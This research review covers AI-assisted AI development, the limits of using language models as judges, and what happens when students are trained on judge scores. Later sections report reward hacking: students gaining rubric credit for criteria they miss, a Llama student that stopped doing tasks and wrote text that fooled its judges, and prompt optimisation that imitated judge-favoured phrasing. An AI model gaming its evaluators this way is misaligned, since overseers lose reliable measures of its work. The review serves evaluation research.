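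The raters placed less than 1% of the work at AL4 in February, so they could not have been wrongly placing even 5% of other work there. If this error rate was still at most 1% in August, at least 25% of the work was really at AL4 by then. But the error rate may have risen, because as more work approaches the boundary between AL3 and AL4, a generous rater has more hard cases in which to choose the higher level. A change of rating model between the two dates could also have affected the trend.

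An outside assessment followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR based this partly on a set of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

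These figures concern the speed of progress, so they neither confirm nor contradict the claim that Claude leads 26% of the work, but they are evidence that doesn't depend on Claude's view of its own contribution. METR was also cautious about people's views of their own contributions. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

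Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and to have them monitor measurements such as the index. These evaluators could test the 26% most directly by rating a random sample of the same work records before seeing Claude's ratings.

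## Can a model judge answers that it could not have written?

Developers who use a model to judge a stronger student assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are right. If most tasks were like this, a developer whose student had caught up with the best available models could still use those models as judges.

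The argument holds only if the judge can test the answer without having known it beforehand, or has knowledge that does not come from the answer. A judge can test the two factors, for example, or a program that has to pass a set of tests. Neither condition holds when a judge that doesn't know the capital of Tanzania reads the false claim that it is Dar es Salaam. Nothing in the sentence shows that it is wrong, so the judge can only go by how plausible it sounds.

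### Misled by the answers on show

A model can still misjudge answers to a problem that it can solve itself. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged answers to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers in the prompt misled it. They compared three prompts on 20 cases. With the default prompt, GPT-4 got 14 wrong. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it got 6 wrong, and in many cases its own working repeated the same mistake as the answers it was grading. It got 3 wrong when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had produced earlier without seeing those answers.

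With only 20 cases, the fall from 14 to 6 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall from 6 to 3 could easily be. The models are also long outdated. The experiment is interesting because the third prompt gave GPT-4 no new knowledge. It only kept GPT-4's own solution separate from the answers it was judging.

However, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that 15 of GPT-4's own reference answers to MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions were either wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

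### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a larger test, *JudgeBench*, reasoning that a model that answers a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others will also struggle to tell those answers apart. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics problems and programming tasks several times each, and checked the answers against ground truth. They then made 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers, a judge could learn little from their style.

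Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of four of the judges got right.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
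| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

A judge that guessed at random each time would pick the right answer in both orders for only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing.

The best reasoning models of 2026 have probably passed these scores, but small open judges have not. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports 56.5% for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a model trained specifically to judge. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, measured 61.1% for Qwen3-8B and 61.5% for Qwen3-32B, with each limited to 64 tokens of output. On RewardBench, where the pairs are easier, the larger model led by 86.8% to 77.8%. Quadrupling the size of the judge therefore helped on easy pairs but made almost no difference on JudgeBench, at least when the judge had no room to work through the problem. (Nandakishore showed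 the larger model each pair in one order only, so guessing would give it 50%.)

Tan and colleagues also tested directly whether checking is easier than producing, by asking four models to solve the problems they had judged.

| Model | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging | All: solving | All: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
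| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

Overall, most of the models were about as good at judging as at solving. All four judged mathematics better than they solved it, but judged code worse than they wrote it. Tan and colleagues conclude that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot. Another likely reason is that a judge can compare a number with its own result, while two correct programs may have no lines in common. With only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, the individual figures are imprecise, but the direction is the same for every model.

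Llama's results on the reasoning problems are odder, because it solved 67.9% of them but picked the right answer in only 54.1% of the pairs. It would probably have done better to solve each problem without seeing the candidate answers and then choose the one that matched its own. The prompt told it to write its own answer first, but also showed it both candidates, as the second of Zheng and colleagues' prompts did. The comparison slightly favors solving, because Llama had to pick the right answer in both orders but had to solve each problem only once.

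Specialised training can make up for some lack of ability. In Nandakishore's tests, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, reached 76.4% on JudgeBench, far ahead of the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. A model this small probably could not solve three quarters of those problems itself. However, JudgeBench has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained reward models on similar problems. Tan and colleagues suspected that this had happened with RewardBench's reasoning sections, where the best reward models had reached 97%.

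### Questions the judge gets wrong

Krumdick and colleagues sorted a judge's verdicts by whether the judge could answer the same question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour writing and checking each one. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for the first year. The researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions, with corrected reference answers, and collected six models' answers to all 200. Three annotators checked each model's answer using the reference answer and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

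Five of the models then served as judges. In the main comparison, they had to choose the correct one of two answers, given no reference answer, one they had written themselves, or the human one. The table gives their agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
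| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did far worse on the questions it had itself answered incorrectly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. When the judges marked one answer at a time, which is how developers usually score a student model, GPT-4o's agreement on such questions was 0.16.

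The middle column shows a limit of Zheng and colleagues' remedy. Giving a judge its own solution helped on questions the judge could answer, but on questions it couldn't, it lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.30 to 0.16. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell whether the solution is helping or hurting on a given question.

In the last column, agreement recovered once the judge had the human reference. This largely rules out the explanation that the questions a judge fails are simply harder for anyone to grade. But some of the recovery was to be expected, because the annotators had used the same reference to mark the answers.

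Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Across all five judges, agreement was 0.69 when they were given human references and 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed, a gap within the margin of error. Agreement fell to 0.46 with no reference and to 0.21 with human references edited to contain a mistake, so a slightly wrong reference was worse than none. Experts can therefore save time by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own, but the answers do need to be checked.

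### Wrong answers with the source text at hand

The judges in these experiments failed mostly because they lacked knowledge. But in a shared task run by Šindelář and Bojar (2025), described in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, the judges had all the information they needed. Each system read a text, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 0 to 100. The organisers then either shuffled the words of the answer or replaced the text with one on an unrelated subject. Either change should have made the ratings fall sharply.

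GPT-4.1 nano's average fell from 65.5 to 13.3 and Gemma 3 27B's from 82.9 to 32.9, while Mistral 7B's fell only from 62.5 to 55.4. Some of the high ratings are more reasonable than they look, because an answer can be true even if the text doesn't support it. In one example, the text was about a Czech party's election committee and the question was about making insulin with bacteria. Gemma gave 95 to an answer that described the process from general knowledge, although the task allowed only answers based on the text.

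Another error can't be explained that way. The text was a fact-check that ended by calling a politician's statement true, but Gemma gave a score of 100 both to the answer that called the statement true and to an answer that called it false. These are small models, and a stronger judge would probably catch such errors, but developers choose models like these when they have millions of answers to rate.

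### Judges no stronger than the student

In *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (August 2026), Luthra, Jain and colleagues tested whether a weak model can recognise a stronger model's better answers. Several of the researchers work for an email security company that often has no correct labels for evaluating its system. GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-7B classified emails as phishing, spam or benign, and each then compared its labels with those of a larger model from the same family.

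| Judge | Chose the larger model's label (of stable verdicts) | Right, when at least one label was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 5% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 38% |
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 26% |
| All three | 22% | 25% |

The judges did worse than chance because the larger model was right far more often when the two disagreed. Luthra and colleagues call this a strong self-preference bias. A simpler explanation is that a model that has labelled an email "spam" will probably choose "spam" again when offered "spam" and "phishing". The judges also saw only labels, with no reasons to check. If the larger model had pointed to a forged sender address, the verdict might have changed, so the result is weak evidence about how well models judge answers that come with reasons.

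A second test compared each model with a version of itself whose prompt included notes on past mistakes. When at least one of the two labels was right, the judge was right in 48% of the verdicts that stayed the same after the labels were swapped. That figure comes mostly from Qwen-7B, because swapping the labels changed GPT-4.1 nano's verdict in 96% of pairs and Gemini's in 74%. All of these results come from one classification task with small, older models.

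JudgeBench contains a similar comparison with longer answers. Tan and colleagues built one set of pairs from GPT-4o's answers and a second from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, slightly less than on its own pairs, so Claude's pairs were also harder in general.

A student's score stops measuring how good it is once the student is as strong as every available judge. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and accepts only answers that match its own. An exact copy of the judge would score 100% and a perfect student would score 80%, so improving beyond the judge's level lowers the score.

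Comparisons between two strong students are also less reliable, because questions that both get right do not separate them and the result depends on the hard ones. In an invented example, a judge picks the better answer 95% of the time on questions it can answer and 60% of the time on the rest. If it can answer 80% of the questions that separate two weak students, it picks correctly on 88% of those questions. If it can answer only 20% of the questions that separate two strong students, it picks correctly on 67%. The same judge's accuracy, measured on last year's weaker students, therefore does not apply to stronger ones.

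Luthra and colleagues propose using a stronger model's labels as the standard instead of asking a model for verdicts. They found that when a student's labels moved closer to the stronger model's, they usually also moved closer to the truth. This link was weakest when the two models were closest in ability. A company that already runs the strongest model has no stronger one to use, so they suggest human corrections in that case.

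### Grading in expert fields

Experts are most expensive in fields such as law and medicine, so a reliable model judge would save the most money there. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), professionals in mental health and dietetics compared pairs of answers. The mental health professionals agreed with the model judge on 60% of pairs and with each other on 72%. In dietetics, the figures were 64% and 75%. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement by only four percentage points. The models of 2024 are outdated, but telling a model to act as an expert cannot give it training it never had.

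The evidence from law is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model graded three models' work on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and that its grades differed substantially from the examining committee's. In *LEXam* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 passed a statistical test of whether a judge can stand in for expert graders of law exams. Each had a winning rate of 0.67, meaning that it did as well as two of the three experts, within the test's tolerance. The experts' grades correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.75, so the standard was not very demanding.

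*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge accepted a wrong answer in 0.9% of cases and rejected a right one in 10.8%, often because it was not specific enough. The judge would therefore have put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, while the human raters put it at 72%. Rejecting right answers is safer than accepting wrong ones if the answers go to clients, but it would penalise a student for being brief.

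The human raters in that study were two of its authors, who did not need legal expertise because they had the official answer and the relevant documents. Similar material may allow a weak model to grade a stronger one. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models remember long tasks, Qwen3-32B graded 300 answers by the much stronger GPT-5.2 and matched the human labels 92.7% of the time. The annotators worked from reference answers, and if the judge did too, it only had to decide whether each answer meant the same thing as the reference.

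### Tools, proofs, rubrics and longer reasoning

Tools can provide both conditions that the argument depends on. A judge that runs a program against tests does not have to trace the code, and one that searches a reliable source can find the capital of Tanzania. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought of, and a search can return the same popular mistake that the student learned.

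Formal proofs are the strongest case, because a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check every step of a proof written in its own language. A developer can therefore accept a proof that neither the judge nor any person has understood. However, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. A student model could prove an easier theorem that looks like the one it was asked for, and someone would have to read the statement to notice. Most requests to a chatbot, such as those for a summary or advice about a contract, have no formal statement.

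Rubrics, which are lists of criteria written by experts, give a judge the expert knowledge it needs to grade open-ended work, much as a reference answer does for a calculation. In the FrontierFinance study, a detailed rubric tripled the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. But experts write the rubric before seeing the answers, so it may omit a sound approach that a strong student finds. The judge then needs its own expertise to assess that approach.

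Longer reasoning can make a judge more accurate on some tasks without help from experts. On JudgeBench, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy by 20 points on reasoning problems and 17 on coding, but by less than 5 on knowledge questions. This is consistent with extra reasoning letting a judge work out a result but not recall a fact it never learned. The knowledge questions include physics problems that need some calculation, so the gain on pure recall may be even smaller.

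A judge may pick the right final answer without finding the error in the wrong one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats picking the right answer and finding errors as different abilities and recommends measuring both. The difference matters when a developer wants to know whether a medical or legal argument is sound and there is no final number to compare.

For questions that none of these methods covers, a developer still needs experts once the student model has caught up with its judges. Statistically correcting the judges' verdicts can at best halve the number of expert labels required. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest having the experts check the reference answers first. In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter judge given a correct human reference could be more accurate than GPT-4o without one.

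## What happens when a student is trained on a judge's scores?

When a developer trains a student on a judge's scores, the judge's mistakes affect what the student writes next, because training favours whatever scored well. The developer can use the scores to choose examples for the student to copy, to pair better answers with worse ones, or to directly reward each answer the student writes. These methods differ mainly in how far they let the student drift towards the judge's mistakes.

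### Selecting training data

Choosing examples is the safest use of scores, since a rater can only pick from existing texts. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned LLaMA on them with Alpaca's settings. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut training time from 80 minutes to 14.

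GPT-4 then compared the new students with Alpaca on four sets of instructions, 730 in all, judging each pair of answers in both orders. The students trained on the selected examples did better on all four sets. They also beat students trained on 9,000 examples chosen at random, so the ratings mattered, not just the smaller number of examples.

The rater, ChatGPT, and the judge, GPT-4, scoring similar answers highly because both come from OpenAI is unlikely to fully explain the result. Selection also worked on three of the four sets with Claude 2 as the rater. In addition, three people compared the 13-billion-parameter students on 160 instructions. By majority vote, 64 comparisons were ties, and the rest split 63 to 33 in favor of AlpaGasus over Alpaca, which would rarely happen by chance.

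The gain almost disappears on tests with known answers. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter students.

| Test | 9,000 random examples | 9,229 selected examples | All 52,002 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 |

Discarding four fifths of the data lowered the student's MMLU score by two points, and its gains on the other tests were all under a point. People and GPT-4 preferred its answers, but it did not have more knowledge. The selection also removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and in GPT-4's comparison the student showed no advantage at coding.

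### Preferences from people and from models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same instruction. A reward model learns from their choices, and the student trains to raise its score from the reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the AI's probability of preferring one answer replaces a person's, so the method depends on how well the two match and how the AI's bias affects the student. The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A model chose between answers according to written principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness.

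*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human feedback on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found that students trained on either performed about equally well. According to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), human raters assessed the students, so the result did not depend on the judgement of the model that supplied the labels. Students also improved when the labelling model was no larger than the student, and even when it was the same model. A judge can therefore help a student that is already as strong as itself, at least for a while and on tasks where the goal is to satisfy people's preferences. The comparison used 2023 models and provides little evidence about the accuracy of difficult answers, which human raters often misjudge too.

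### Rubric scores as rewards

Lee and colleagues also left out the reward model and used a model's scores directly as rewards, which worked better than their standard method. Developers now often do this with rubrics. For each instruction, a rubric lists criteria c_1 to c_K with weights w_1 to w_K, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

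r = Σ w_k z_k / Σ w_k,

where z_k is 1 if the judge accepts criterion k and 0 if it does not. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a reward for a checkable answer is a special case, with one criterion and a program in place of the judge.

Two systems that train models to write research reports illustrate current practice. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 2, and the model being trained also earns rewards for citations, searches and format. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge is the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scores each criterion from 0 to 4 and is also given the supporting evidence for factual criteria.

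The judge's scoring scale matters because, in the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the student learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen students with judges that scored each criterion either as pass or fail, or on a scale from 0 to 10. The finer scale reduced ties in all eight set-ups and produced better students in 10 of 16 comparisons.

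More accurate judgments did not always produce a better student. Zhang and colleagues found that when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, the finer scale made its judgments less accurate for both students in both medicine and science, yet students trained on those scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. Many of those differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is also from the same family as this judge, so it may have rewarded some of the same faults.

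### Why an accurate judge can fail

Suppose a judge scores 999 answers in 1,000 correctly and gives the other an undeserved perfect score (these figures are invented). The judge would do very well on a test of ordinary answers. If a developer has a student write four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of the four is overrated is 0.4%. If the student writes 1,000 answers, the chance rises to 63%, and any overrated answer gets or ties for the highest score.

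Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes what the student writes. If the student writes eight answers to each of 10,000 instructions, about 80 of the 80,000 answers will be overrated. If seven answers to an instruction earn 0.5 and an overrated one earns 1, DeepSeek's formula for A, which measures each reward against the group's average, gives the overrated answer 2.6 and the others −0.4. Training then makes that kind of answer more common in the next round. The judge is still as accurate on ordinary answers as before, but the student writes fewer of them.

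Random noise in the scores is less dangerous. If quality and noise both follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 3 points above average is, on average, only half that much better, or 1.5 points. Choosing a higher-scoring answer still gives a better answer on average. True quality falls only when higher scores stop going with higher quality. This can happen when a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and the student then writes answers longer than any in the reward model's training data.

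### A formula for best-of-n selection

Overoptimisation means raising a proxy score past the point where true quality rises with it. The standard measurements are old and come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers in place of people. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised GPT-3 models against a small reward model and measured true quality with the large one.

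In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The model's weights stay the same, but the selected answers come from a different distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the original one is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of this divergence, and with the average quality of unselected answers set to zero, true quality closely followed

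R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). True quality peaks there at α²/(4β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2.

| Answers per question (n) | Distance (d) | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
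| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. Going from 16 answers to 147 takes about nine times as much computation for a small gain, and going beyond 147 makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

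For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), which rises and falls in a similar way. Students reached higher true quality when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a student directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. The same curve fit the results, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality.

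These experiments used the large reward model's scores as the standard of quality, so they could not show what happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

### A good correlation can hide poor choices

A judge can also do badly at best-of-n selection when n is only 4. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many developers would accept. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random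 selection. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. An invented case with two prompts shows how this works.

| | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy prompt, answer B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard prompt, answer A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard prompt, answer B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

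The correlation over the four rows is 0.95 because the judge correctly gives higher scores to the answers to the easy prompt. Yet for both prompts, it scores the worse answer higher. In the real data, differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Within a prompt, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was only 0.27.

Ties made matters worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons, and when the top answers tie, the choice between them is random. When GPT-5 instead compared two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring.

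An easy test set hides the problem. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, but GPT-5 was no better at separating the good answers. All of these figures depend on the dataset's reference scores being correct, which Landesberg did not check independently.

He did not train any students either, but the same weakness should matter in reinforcement learning. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the information in the judge's scores about which prompts are easy. Only the differences between answers to the same prompt remain, and GPT-5 was bad at judging those.

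### Students trained with a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using rubric scores as the reward. Either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B judged which criteria each answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the students but was not used to train them. On ordinary medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

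Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the student had just gained credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Field | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
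| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini had wrongly accepted only about 10% of the medical criteria on ordinary answers. New credits were likely to contain more errors than that, because a judge whose verdicts on a criterion are inconsistent will sometimes switch to accepting it. But inconsistency doesn't explain why the share of new credits that were wrong kept rising. It rose because the student was learning to get credit for criteria its answers didn't meet.

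HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same pattern. The student trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the student trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a point without making it, or were merely on the right topic.

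A stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained student to the model it started from when they saw the rubric, but preferred the starting model when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular points, so the student made more claims. Their evidence is a correlation, and no people compared the two models' answers overall. The judges could have been wrong when they worked without the rubric, though one would expect a biased judge to prefer longer answers, and these preferred the shorter ones.

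### Do reasoning judges help?

A judge that reasons before scoring usually agrees better with the standard it has to match. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether such a judge also trains better students. They adapted the design of Gao and colleagues, using gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge, whose scores from 0 to 9 defined the quality of an answer. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, some with reasoning and some without, and then used these smaller judges to reward students with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

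| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge (alpha) | What happened to the students' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.90 | fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 0.86 | fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.86 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.89 | rose to a high level |

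Nearly all the students ended up with almost perfect scores from the judge that trained them. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict whether the gold judge would also rate its student highly. The gold judge gave high scores to the student of a 4-billion-parameter judge with an alpha of 0.86, but not to the student of a much larger judge with an alpha of 0.90. When judges did not reason, making them larger only delayed the decline in the gold judge's scores for their students.

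The success of the reasoning judges turned out to be misleading. The researchers read 100 answers from a Llama student with 8 billion parameters and found that it had stopped doing the tasks and instead wrote text that led the judge to approve its answers. The gold judge failed to detect this, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave this student 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

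Gao and colleagues had thought their models were too weak for this manipulation. It most likely worked on the gold judge because the smaller judges had copied the gold judge's reasoning. A closer copy shares more of the original's blind spots, so a student that learns to fool the copy will often fool the original too. The judges that had not copied the reasoning had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could detect their students' manipulation.

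These experiments therefore don't show that reasoning judges produce better students. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites other work in which reasoning judges did better than non-reasoning judges on validation tests but lost that advantage, and often did worse, when their scores were used to train students.

### Losses measured against ground truth

Experiments with known answers are more convincing than those that rely on a gold judge, because a student may be able to fool the judge. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions earned steadily higher proxy rewards, but its accuracy on 320 questions kept out of training fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal phrasing.

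The decline started early in the 476-step training run. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the proxy reward rose. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01 at that point, far less than in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, so a student can evidently get worse while staying very close to its starting point.

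*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks for which a program can compute the true reward of every answer. A control student trained on this exact reward, while other students trained on faulty checkers that accepted some answers they should have rejected. Students trained on the main faulty checker earned less true reward than the control in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most repetitions. A second faulty checker reduced true reward by more than the first.

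Adjusting a system's prompts to raise a judge's scores can have the same effect as training a model's weights on those scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an automatic optimiser repeatedly altered an AI agent and kept the changes that a judge scored well. The agent came to imitate phrasing that the judge scored highly. On 47 contract analyses, the pass rate reached 100%, compared with 68.1% for a clean baseline.

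### Stopping early

If true quality rises before it falls, a developer can stop training at the peak. The training score doesn't show when that is, because it usually keeps rising to the end. Many developers instead penalise distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better quality at a given distance, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a penalty did not prevent the decline in true quality under judges without reasoning.

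Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They showed the student the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how probable those answers were for the same student without the rubric. This probability rises as the student learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, it stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. A developer can compute this signal for any student it owns, but can't use it to find what the rubric leaves out, because it measures how well the student has absorbed the rubric.

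### Fresh labels and retrained judges

A reward model goes wrong on answers unlike those it learned from, so a developer can collect new labels on the student's latest answers and train it again. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should gain. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, total quality is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

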